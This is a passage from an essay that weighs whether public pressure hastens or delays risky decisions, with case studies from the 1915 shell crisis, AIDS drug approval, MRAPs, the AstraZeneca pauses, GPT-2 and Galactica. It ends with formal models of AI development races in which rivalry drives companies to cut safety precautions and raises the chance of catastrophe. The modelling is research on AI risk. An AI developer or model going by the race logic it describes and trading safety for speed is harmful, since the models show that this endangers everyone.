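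Aldrich feels certain that he and his colleagues would have called off the launch if they had met that morning and learned of the engineers' objection. The Rogers Commission agreed that a launch would have been highly unlikely if they had known all the facts. It is easier to be certain of this after the accident than before it, but if they are right, a month of ridicule had not made another delay intolerable to senior managers, and the missing information mattered more than the coverage. The flight schedule is more likely to have contributed, because it affected both NASA's preparations and its relations with Thiokol. If coverage had been favourable all month, Marshall's managers would still have trusted the joint and Thiokol would still have feared for its contract. NASA would probably still have launched on the same cold morning after missing its chance on Sunday and being stopped by the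 winds on Monday.

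## The view that public pressure corrects harmful delay

Delay also harms people, and officials rarely meet them. Most of the people who die while a regulator takes an extra year to approve a good drug never learn that it could have helped them. Supporters of this view think officials overlook these losses, usually without ill will, because nobody makes them consider the harm. Newspapers and campaigners can do that by counting the deaths or by bringing surviving patients to meet officials.

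In the worked example, criticism of delay left the public better off when the developer had underestimated what users were losing. Real cases are harder to judge because a change that follows a complaint is weak evidence that the complaint helped. A stronger case requires evidence that waiting did serious harm, that the pressure shortened the wait, and that the gain outweighed any mistakes caused by rushing. In three well-known examples, the evidence of harm is good, but the evidence on the other two points is less complete.

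### Britain's shell crisis, 1915

Britain entered the First World War with an arms industry sized for a small army. Sir John French, who commanded the British forces in France, claimed that in late September 1914 he was receiving seven shells per gun per day, when his guns had been firing twice that. Britain's National Archives (2015) attributes the shortage to a peacetime purchasing system. Sir Stanley von Donop, the general in charge of equipping the army, told a separate contracts branch what he needed and had little power to hurry the factories.

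In March 1915 Sir John French attacked at Neuve Chapelle and took the village, but he failed to break through and blamed a lack of ammunition. He complained privately to the War Office and then publicly to a news agency. On 20 April the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said in Newcastle that there was "not one word of truth" in claims that a shortage was hampering the army. On 9 May French attacked again, at Aubers Ridge. A 40-minute bombardment left most of the German barbed wire standing, and more than 11,500 men became casualties that day.

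French then had evidence of the shortage passed to Charles Repington, the military correspondent of The Times, who was staying at his headquarters. On 14 May the newspaper printed Repington's dispatch, which called the lack of high explosive "a fatal bar to our success". High-explosive shells could wreck trenches and wire, but the army mostly had shrapnel shells, which scatter metal balls and work best against men in the open. On 21 May the Daily Mail, which Lord Northcliffe owned along with The Times, accused the war secretary, Lord Kitchener, of a "grave error" over the shells. Kitchener was a national hero, and stockbrokers burned copies of the paper. Five days later the government announced a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George, according to The National Archives' *Munitions, more munitions, always more munitions* (2015).

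Shell output at least tripled within a year, according to two sets of figures. *A War of Machinery*, by Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, gives deliveries of 2.3 million shells in the third quarter of 1915 and 8.8 million in the second quarter of 1916. Packer's *The Coalition of 1915–1916* (2011) cites Lloyd George's memoirs for a rise from 70,000 shells a week in May 1915 to 238,000 in January 1916. The two sets must measure different things, since the quarterly figures imply more than 500,000 shells a week in early 1916.

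Much of the early rise came from orders the War Office had already placed, including the shells that British guns fired in the autumn of 1915. Walter Layton, the Ministry's own director of statistics, wrote in 1919 that its shell orders produced nothing until the beginning of 1916. Von Donop, who had a reputation to defend, made the same point with more feeling. But contractors had been missing their delivery dates by wide margins, often because they had plenty of one component and none of another. The National Archives credits the new Ministry with moving parts to whichever firms were closest to finishing. The Ministry also organised hand grenade production, which reached 800,000 a week by November 1915.

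The strongest objection concerns the quality of the shells. In April 1915 George Booth, a businessman who chaired a War Office committee on arms output, wanted to keep inspection strict because he thought troops would rather have shells they could trust than more shells. From June, Lloyd George put quantity first. A senior official told him that faster supply would require simpler specifications and the "removal of all delays in inspection". Von Donop was soon reporting shells that burst too early, a fault that could destroy the gun and kill its crew. About 30% of the shells the British fired in the Somme offensive, which began in July 1916, were duds, according to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis.

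Even at that rate, some 6 million of the 8.8 million shells from the spring of 1916 would have worked, compared with at most 2.3 million from the summer before. But these figures overstate the Ministry's success. Factories lacked the special lathes needed for high-explosive shells, so they made many shrapnel shells on general-purpose machines. The drive for numbers therefore left the army short of high-explosive shells, the type Repington had said it lacked.

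Blaming newspapers for all of this would be unfair, because any government that converted its industry so quickly would have had duds. In 1914-1918-online's *Shells Crisis of 1915* (2016), the historian Hew Strachan describes how France simplified its shells by making them in two parts and Germany replaced steel with cast iron, with similar accidents.

Historians also doubt that the press brought about the political change. Asquith agreed to share power with the Conservatives on 17 May, four days before the Daily Mail's attack, so the attack cannot have caused the coalition. The Times dispatch came early enough to matter, but so did Lord Fisher's resignation as head of the navy on 15 May over the failing Dardanelles campaign. Packer thinks the underlying cause was that the government was not winning the war. Pugh (1974), in *Asquith, Bonar Law and the First Coalition*, sees the coalition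 as an attempt to avoid a wartime election. Strachan says only that the government fell "in part" over shells. Newspapers were also not the only source of complaint. Cloke (2015), in *The Liberal–Tory Coalition of 1915*, reports the historian Nigel Keohane's point that 139 Conservative members of parliament were serving at the front and brought back news of the shortage themselves.

The newspapers can more plausibly be credited with the Ministry of Munitions than with the coalition, though the case is not simple. A cabinet committee under Lloyd George had been dealing with munitions since 8 April, and by the end of that month Kitchener was close to accepting that the War Office could not manage production alone. Asquith had meant to make Lloyd George war secretary. According to Packer, he created the munitions post for him instead because Kitchener, whom the Daily Mail had attacked, was too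 popular with the public to remove.

French's motives were mixed as well, since he could blame his failed attacks on a shell shortage. But the shortage was real, and the prime minister had publicly denied it. Without pressure from the press, Britain would probably still have centralised shell production, perhaps some months later. That delay would have had little effect on the supply of shells in 1915, but a larger one by the Battle of the Somme in 1916.

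### AIDS activists and the FDA

By 1988 AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans, and most people who developed it died within about two years. The FDA had approved one drug against the virus, AZT. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York the year before, argued that the agency's usual caution made no sense for patients who would die before the trials ended.

On 11 October 1988 about 1,500 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, according to ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. *All in Good Time*, a timeline in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, puts the crowd at 1,000 and the arrests at 175. The organisers briefed reporters in advance and gave demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and approval procedures. ACT UP said it did not want drugs released without evidence of safety or efficacy. "We are simply asking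 the FDA to do it quicker", it said, as quoted in WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025).

Ten days after the protest, the FDA published rules that let a drug for a life-threatening disease win approval after mid-sized trials, without the large final ones. Federal regulations take longer than ten days to write, and a White House task force on reducing regulation, led by Vice President George Bush, had asked for faster procedures that August, before the protest. Activists had been pressing for them since 1987 and may have influenced the request, but drug companies and a government that disliked regulation also wanted them.

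The activists' influence is easier to see in smaller decisions. Doctors had used ganciclovir for years to treat an eye infection that was blinding people with AIDS. They had done so without a controlled trial, partly because they were unwilling to let patients on a placebo go blind. At a federal hearing in February 1989, ACT UP protested against the FDA's refusal to widen access. According to POZ, the agency widened access that month and approved the drug for sale a few months later.

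Didanosine, or ddI, was the larger test. From the autumn of 1989 its maker, Bristol-Myers, supplied it to thousands of patients outside the trials, under a scheme that activists had helped to design. The FDA approved it in October 1991, before the main trials had finished. The agency relied heavily on patients' counts of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. The count served as a surrogate, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In December 1992 the FDA formalized this practice in a rule called accelerated approval. The rule let a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate that was reasonably likely to predict real benefit, provided that the company ran further trials to confirm the benefit.

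Critics had good reason to ask whether patients gained anything. The Concorde trial, which published its full results in 1994, followed 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Half took AZT at once and half waited until they fell ill. Those who started at once had higher CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of them were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited. Evidently, a patient's CD4 count could rise without the patient being any better off. The FDA approved another drug, zalcitabine, for use with AZT in June 1992, but in a trial of about 1,000 patients who had already taken AZT, the combination worked no better overall than AZT alone.

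Didanosine did well in later trials. In 1992 a study found that patients who switched to it from AZT went longer without new AIDS illnesses, though they did not clearly live longer. In 1995 two large trials, one mainly European and one American, showed that didanosine taken with AZT slowed the disease more than AZT alone, and the European one also found fewer deaths. By then the drug had been approved for four years and had inflamed some patients' pancreases, in a few cases fatally. The risk the FDA took on didanosine turned out well, but nobody could have known in October 1991 that it would turn out better than the one on zalcitabine.

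By 1994 some of the activists had changed their minds about speed. Mark Harrington, who had helped write the handbook for the 1988 protest, was now a leader of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split from ACT UP in 1992. In June 1994 TAG and several allies asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, on the little evidence that its maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, then had. They wanted a trial with many thousands of patients to show whether people who took the drug lived longer. Other AIDS groups were furious. Project Inform, in San Francisco, and its allies replied that dying patients could not wait for such a trial and had a right to take the risk.

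TAG's argument was partly about who would be harmed by a mistake. Once a drug is on sale, few patients will join a trial in which they might not get it, and its maker has less reason to run one. In the terms of Carpenter's model, early approval can end learning about the drug along with the wait for it. Doctors may then prescribe it for years without knowing whether it works, or when to start it. Future patients bear much of that loss, and they have no part in the protest.

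The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995, about three months after Hoffmann-La Roche applied. A trial reported the following year found that it helped patients when they took it with zalcitabine, but the body absorbed only about 4% of each dose, and the company later replaced the pill with a better one. Ritonavir, a rival protease inhibitor, won approval in March 1996 after a trial of 1,090 people with advanced disease had shown within months that it reduced deaths. That result supports TAG's belief that proper evidence need not take years, at least for a drug with a large effect. The other side could argue that a long delay would have been terrible, since the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997 as combinations containing these drugs came into wide use.

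Determining whether faster approval has helped or harmed patients in general requires statistical studies of many drugs. The activists' history shows only that well-informed people focused on the same disease could disagree about when to approve drugs once the worst of the delay had ended.

### Armoured vehicles in Iraq

American troops in Iraq travelled mostly in Humvees, light trucks with flat bottoms that caught the full force of a bomb buried in the road. Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, sit higher and have V-shaped hulls that push the blast outwards. South Africa had used vehicles of this kind since the 1970s. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq made an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs, but the Marine Corps did not meet the request for well over a year.

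Robert Gates became defense secretary in December 2006. In his memoir, *Duty* (2014), he says he learned from a USA Today report in April 2007 that Marines riding in MRAPs, armored vehicles built to withstand mines, had come through more than 300 attacks without a death. On 2 May 2007 he made the MRAP the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority. Time reported that the department went on to buy some 27,000 of the vehicles for $45 billion.

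INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, notes that the Pentagon did not deploy MRAPs in large numbers until almost five years into the fighting, and attributes the change to Gates's "decisive intervention". It was replying to Steven Chill, who took part in the Marine Corps' decisions and maintained that the Corps had not stalled. According to Small Wars Journal, supporters inside the military had been arguing for the vehicles for years. They had struggled to get past officials who preferred to spend the money on other things.

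The USA Today report was hardly a campaign, since it praised the vehicles and said the Pentagon already hoped to send more. By Gates's account, he learned something from it that his staff had not told him, so it influenced him more by informing him than by embarrassing him. The sharper criticism came after he had decided. In a mid-2007 speech printed in the Congressional Record (2007), a member of Congress calculated that roadside bombs had killed 309 Americans so far that year and that 207 to 247 of them would have lived if they had been in MRAPs. That is roughly 30 to 40 avoidable deaths for every month of delay, a plainer figure than most arguments about release dates have had.

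Estimates of how many lives MRAPs saved differ widely. Gates spoke in 2011 of "thousands and thousands". That year the military put the total as high as 40,000, a figure that a senior defense official later called overstated, according to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. It was certainly too high, because about 6,500 American service members had died in Iraq and Afghanistan by then, from all causes, and 40,000 more deaths would have made the wars about seven times as deadly. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* gives a later Pentagon minimum of just over 2,000. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, said that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee, according to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012).

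The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found that the MRAP had almost no advantage over the vehicles it replaced. Their 2010 paper, *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army’s Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, used restricted Army data to study two changes. From late 2005 the Army replaced lightly protected vehicles with medium ones, chiefly Humvees armoured at the factory. From late 2007 it replaced medium vehicles with heavy ones such as MRAPs. In an essay published in July 2012, they concluded that the switch to medium vehicles had saved one life in infantry units for every seven vehicles, at $1 million to $2 million a life. The heavy vehicles had saved no more lives than the medium ones but cost about three times as much, at $600,000 each, as Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* reported. The MRAP programme office objected strongly to their data.

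These findings can conflict even if both sides reported their numbers honestly, because they measure different things. Carter's ratio covers only people in vehicles hit by bombs, so it leaves out the effects of better-protected soldiers taking more dangerous roads or insurgents building bigger bombs. Rohlfs and Sullivan looked at deaths in whole units, which include such effects. But critics pointed out that their analysis did not account for what killed each soldier or whether the soldier was in a vehicle. Most MRAPs also reached Iraq in late 2007 and 2008, when violence there was falling for other reasons. With few deaths left to prevent, a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

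If the programme saved 2,000 lives, the Pentagon's minimum, its $45 billion cost comes to $22.5 million per life. American transport regulators at the time were willing to spend $6 million to $9 million to prevent a death, and by that standard the programme would have had to save at least 5,000 people. The calculation should also count the lost limbs and burns it prevented, which would reduce that number. Even so, the MRAP looks expensive on the Pentagon's minimum, and on the economists' figures most of the money bought no benefit over an armoured Humvee.

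If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, an earlier embarrassment is better evidence for the second view, because it was followed by increased production of armoured Humvees, the medium vehicles that they estimate saved lives cheaply. In December 2004 a soldier asked Gates's predecessor, Donald Rumsfeld, in front of reporters, why troops had to search rubbish tips for scrap metal to armour their trucks. Rumsfeld answered that "you go to war with the army you have". Within days the Army had arranged to raise production of the Humvees from about 450 a month to 550.

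### When demands for speed are likely to be right

In all three cases somebody could put a rough figure on the harm from waiting, whether in shells per gun, deaths from AIDS or soldiers killed by roadside bombs, and officials could check it. The New York Tribune had no such figure in 1861 and could say only that the army had not yet marched. A figure can still be misleading, as the Pentagon's 40,000 was, but people can dispute and correct it.

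A remedy also already existed, or nearly did. Manufacturers knew how to make shells, and marines had survived hundreds of attacks in MRAPs. When decision-makers are already fairly sure that something works, another month of study will rarely change their answer, and delay mostly does harm. AIDS drugs fit this pattern least well. ACT UP was right that patients were dying and that the FDA could work faster, but nobody yet knew whether most of the drugs in question worked. The campaign did best with ganciclovir, which doctors had already seen preserve patients' sight.

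The people who demanded speed often stood to suffer if haste led to mistakes. This was most true of the AIDS activists, many of whom had the disease and would take the pills themselves. That gave them a reason to weigh the harm from waiting against the harm from error, and TAG's change of mind suggests that some of them did. Marine commanders who asked for MRAPs would send their own troops out in them, although taxpayers bore the loss if the vehicles were a poor buy. The shell crisis fits less well. French's soldiers needed the ammunition, but Northcliffe was in no danger from faulty fuses, and the gunners who died when shells burst early had not chosen to relax the inspections.

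Successful campaigns also had help from people who knew the subject well. French supplied Repington's evidence, ACT UP's members had studied drug regulation in detail, and the praise in USA Today came from a Marine general in Iraq. Newspapers and protests publicized this knowledge after officials had failed to act on it. Publicity cannot contribute such knowledge when outsiders know only that something is late.

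## The view that public alarm holds back useful technology

The argument for this view is that the victims of a bad product are easier to identify than the people who lose by waiting for a good one. People can also blame an injury on the company that made the product or the official who allowed it. Reporters and campaigners can only tell the stories of people they can find, so they mostly cover products that went wrong. Officials and executives who want to avoid blame then wait too long to approve or release new products.

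Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, has made this argument about one technology after another. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) calls fear "an extremely powerful motivating force" in policy debates. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the same idea to AI. Thierer also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people learn to be safe largely through trial and error, and that if they may try nothing until they know the outcome, they lose the chance to find ways of reducing existing dangers.

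In a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that there was "a full-blown moral panic about AI right now" and that people were using the panic to demand restrictions. He said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths.

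People were still making this argument in 2026. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, cites Thierer to support the claim that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". President Trump made a political version of the argument that September, when he promised never to stifle AI's growth.

Calling a fear a panic does not show that it is unfounded. Andreessen himself wrote that a moral panic may inflate a legitimate concern, so someone still has to assess the concern. He also divided supporters of AI restrictions into "Baptists", who believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who profit from it. The same division could apply to opponents of restrictions, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies.

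The argument fits regulators better than companies. An official gains little by approving a drug early, but a company that holds back a product loses sales, so it already takes into account at least part of what customers lose by waiting. The victims of a bad product are also not always visible. A painkiller that slightly raises the risk of heart attacks may kill thousands of people whose deaths look like any others. And the people harmed by waiting can organise, as the AIDS activists did.

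### The AstraZeneca suspensions, March 2021

Europe's suspensions of the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 are a good test of this view, because researchers have since estimated the harm from both suspending the vaccine and continuing to use it. In early March 2021 Austria stopped using one batch after a recipient died with blood clots, and several countries took similar steps. On 15 March Germany suspended the vaccine altogether. Its vaccine regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, had counted seven cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain among 1.6 million people vaccinated, when it would have expected about one. Italy, France and Spain quickly followed. By 16 March, 17 of the EU's 27 members had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*.

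Germany paused AstraZeneca's vaccine on technical advice, but the countries that followed had less of that advice and more fear of criticism. France's health minister had said only days before that there was "no reason to suspend", Horowitz and Mueller (2021) reported in *Europe's Vaccine Suspension May Be Driven as Much by Politics as Science*. An anonymous Italian official told them that Roberto Speranza, Italy's health minister, had warned the prime minister of unbearable public pressure if Italy alone kept using a vaccine that others considered too dangerous. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, said openly that the choice was "a political one", Reuters reported. In a snap poll, 54% of Germans thought their country's pause was right and 39% thought it was wrong, according to SABC News' *Most Germans believe it was right to pause AstraZeneca shots*.

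The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, had never recommended a halt. On 18 March it published its preliminary review, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and they had fewer clots overall than the agency would have expected without it. But there were 18 reports of clots in the brain's veins and seven of clotting in many vessels at once, and nine of these 25 people had died. Among people under 50, the agency would have expected 1.35 cases of the brain clots within two weeks of vaccination, but doctors had reported 12. The agency concluded that a link between the vaccine and these rare clots was possible but unproven, and that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

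Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) report in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* that 15 of the 18 governments that had suspended the vaccine reinstated it within hours. Most pauses therefore lasted about a week or less. Denmark and Norway never reinstated the vaccine.

Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, roughly estimated how many deaths stopping vaccination would cause. In their model, 500 days without vaccination led to about 9,000 more Covid deaths in Italy and 1,200 more in France than 500 days of vaccination at 100,000 doses a day. They estimated that the AstraZeneca vaccine would cause no more than 300 deaths in France, even if it had caused every suspected clot and every clot was fatal. But no government planned to stop for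 500 days, and other vaccines stayed in use throughout. Estimates from such models also vary widely. *Scoring my AstraZeneca predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about 1,800 deaths for a one-week halt to all vaccination in France.

The Italian government estimated that its pause in using the AstraZeneca vaccine meant about 200,000 fewer vaccinations. Germany had recorded 31 cases of the brain clots and nine deaths after 2.7 million doses by the end of March, according to Fortune's *Keep using AstraZeneca's vaccine, says EU drug regulator after Germany limits rollout* (2021). At that rate, 200,000 doses would have caused about two cases and less than one death. Covid was then killing several hundred Italians a day, so even a few days' delay in protection could easily have caused more deaths than the pause prevented.

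Many critics worried more about confidence than about lost days. Later studies found that people turned away from the AstraZeneca vaccine but, for the most part, not from vaccination. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not. The pause was associated with 0.52% lower uptake of first doses of any Covid vaccine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people in the other nine countries had also heard about the clots, and a fall in uptake in both groups would not show up in this comparison.

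*Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy*, published on VoxEU by the economists Deiana, Geraci and colleagues, covers Italy alone. After the four-day pause, AstraZeneca injections were 55% below the level they would otherwise have reached, and two weeks later they were 58% below it. The comparison was with the Pfizer vaccine, to which some people switched, so the campaign did not lose all of those injections. In the days before the pause, alarming news reports alone had no measurable effect on injections. Italians became wary when the health authorities suspended the vaccine. Speranza had feared public alarm, but the suspension probably caused more of it than the newspapers had.

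Surveys show a similar pattern. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) found that the share of Europeans unwilling to be vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, and that most of the rise soon faded. In the Netherlands, *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) found slightly less trust in the campaign but no significant change in general willingness to be vaccinated. The estimate by Albanese and colleagues is far more dramatic.

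Albanese and colleagues found that the EMA's statement and the restart raised willingness around Luxembourg by almost 50 percentage points. That estimate is based on about 130 responses, and the true figure could be anywhere from 21 to 83 points.

The main reply to critics of the pauses is that the danger was real. In April the EMA listed the unusual clots as a very rare side effect. Finnish researchers found two cases of brain clots with low platelets among 200,397 people within four weeks of a first dose, according to *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*. At the normal rate they would have expected about 0.04. *Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis following ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* reports that Britain had recorded 443 cases of clots with low platelets in about 49 million doses by June 2022.

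Younger people faced a higher risk from the clots and a lower risk from Covid. Germany stopped routine use of the vaccine in people under 60 on 30 March, and in April British advisers recommended that people under 30 get a different one. Even for younger women, the risks did not clearly outweigh the benefits. *Balancing Benefits and Harms of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that in Lombardy the vaccine prevented one tracked Covid outcome for every 3,063 women under 50 who received it, and was associated with one extra clot for every 23,207. But where another vaccine was available, these women could get protection without that risk, so the age limits made sense.

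Those limits did not depend on the pauses, though. Britain changed its advice without ever suspending the vaccine, and the EMA had opened its investigation before Germany acted. Publicity may still have helped by teaching doctors and patients which symptoms to look for. The case best supports the third view in countries such as Italy and France, whose ministers had defended the vaccine until their neighbours stopped using it. The visibility of the harm also mattered, as the theory predicts. The clots were so unusual that a few dozen cases among millions of people stood out, while people who caught Covid for lack of a dose could not be told apart from other Covid patients.

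### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. The company said it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. That alarm came after OpenAI decided to withhold the model, so it cannot have caused the decision, although OpenAI may have anticipated criticism. Much of the pressure was for releasing the model, since many AI researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results.

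OpenAI's own study, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gave some support to both sides. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version released in August 6.72, so withholding the full model after August gave readers little extra protection. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. A detection program recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought too low to rely on alone. By November, the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

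OpenAI's caution kept most outside researchers from studying the full GPT-2 model for nine months, though a few partners had access and two researchers from Brown University published a copy of similar size in August 2019. Ordinary users lost less, since one of the best-known products built on the full model was AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that appeared a month after the release. People now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm when a developer restricts a model, as they did when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in 2026. But OpenAI did not know in February 2019 how little misuse there would be, and a short delay let it find out while doing little harm.

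### Galactica, 2022

Public criticism changed the decision on Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on 48 million scientific articles. Meta released a public demo on 15 November 2022. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that the model would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything" from a line of text, as quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022).

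Users soon found that Galactica invented information. Asked about bears in space, it produced an article about a Soviet bear named Bars that had supposedly flown aboard Sputnik 2, according to Futurism's *Language Moron*. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, found that searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* reports that Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, worried about papers that looked authoritative but were factually wrong.

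Meta took the demo down on 17 November and thanked the community for its feedback. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it", LeCun complained. "Happy?" The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) summarises his defence that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product, and that it would help scientists write in the way a driving assistant helps a driver. This is a reasonable defence of an experimental tool, but it does not match what he had promised on the first day. He also told one critic to read the section on toxicity and bias in Meta's paper, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, took the withdrawal as an admission that Meta had released Galactica too early.

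Researchers could still download the models, so the withdrawal mainly affected people who wanted to try Galactica in a browser. Some scientists might have found the demo useful for drafting or looking up formulas, and Meta lost the chance to see how they used it. A clearer warning and a more modest description might have answered most of the complaints without closing the demo. But the public had a similar tool thirteen days later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also invented facts and references, but OpenAI kept it online.

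## The view that rivals, money and readiness set the dates

On this view, publicity mostly accompanies decisions made for other reasons. An executive who fears losing customers to a rival, running out of money or releasing a product that does not work will choose much the same date whatever the newspapers print. Reporters then write about the rival, the budget or the faulty product, and their coverage looks like a cause because it appears at about the same time as the decision.

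Some of the earlier cases fit this view. Lincoln's ninety-day regiments were about to go home, and Thiokol feared losing its contract. Opinion polls also support it, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and AI companies would presumably have slowed down if public opinion set the pace. The usual explanation for why they haven't is that they are in an arms race and someone else would build the technology anyway, though the LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. However, the opinions people give pollsters may never lead to lost sales or hostile headlines that would put pressure on executives.

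### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how rivalry alone could lead developers to neglect safety. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

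A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The variable e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to that team, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because the extra risk of disaster matters only if it would have won anyway. Teams therefore keep reducing safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

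s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions.

When µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero, but five teams still face a 60% chance.

The race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. If enmity is again 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the leader can see how close its nearest rival is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

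This model has no journalists or voters, so a reckless race can arise in it without public pressure. But press coverage could change two of the model's inputs. Newspapers that treat a rival's success as a national humiliation may increase enmity, and reports of how close a rival is may supply the kind of information that makes the race more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries instead of companies, similarly includes hostility in what a country gains by winning.

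### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the reasons a company might hurry. Gan's model follows three companies from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make the AI safe, and a catastrophe at any one company would destroy what all three hope to gain.

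A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe, and calls the reduction that a company requires its hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much value a company loses by waiting a month for its profits. π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning that prize. Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

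The hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.50 from each company counting only a third of the danger its own research adds, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. A rule that slowed all three companies equally would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because it would account for all the danger and no company would lose ground to a rival.

| Case | Time to complete the period | Chance of catastrophe |
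|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

Making the prize independent of speed thus achieves about 91% of the improvement that a common rule would. But this share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes of racing. If each company first has to count all the danger from its own research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and then making the prize independent of speed accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The average share across the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

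These numbers rest on assumptions rather than measurements of real companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, and chose the value of κ that produces that result. The calculation therefore counts any haste that discounting and shared danger do not explain as part of the contest, including any caused by fear of ridicule.

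The model suggests a limit on what public pressure can achieve against a single company. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

Companies might race to build artificial general intelligence even if they expect to be worse off for achieving it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that firms do this once a market passes a critical size. They also found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

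### When rivals slow down

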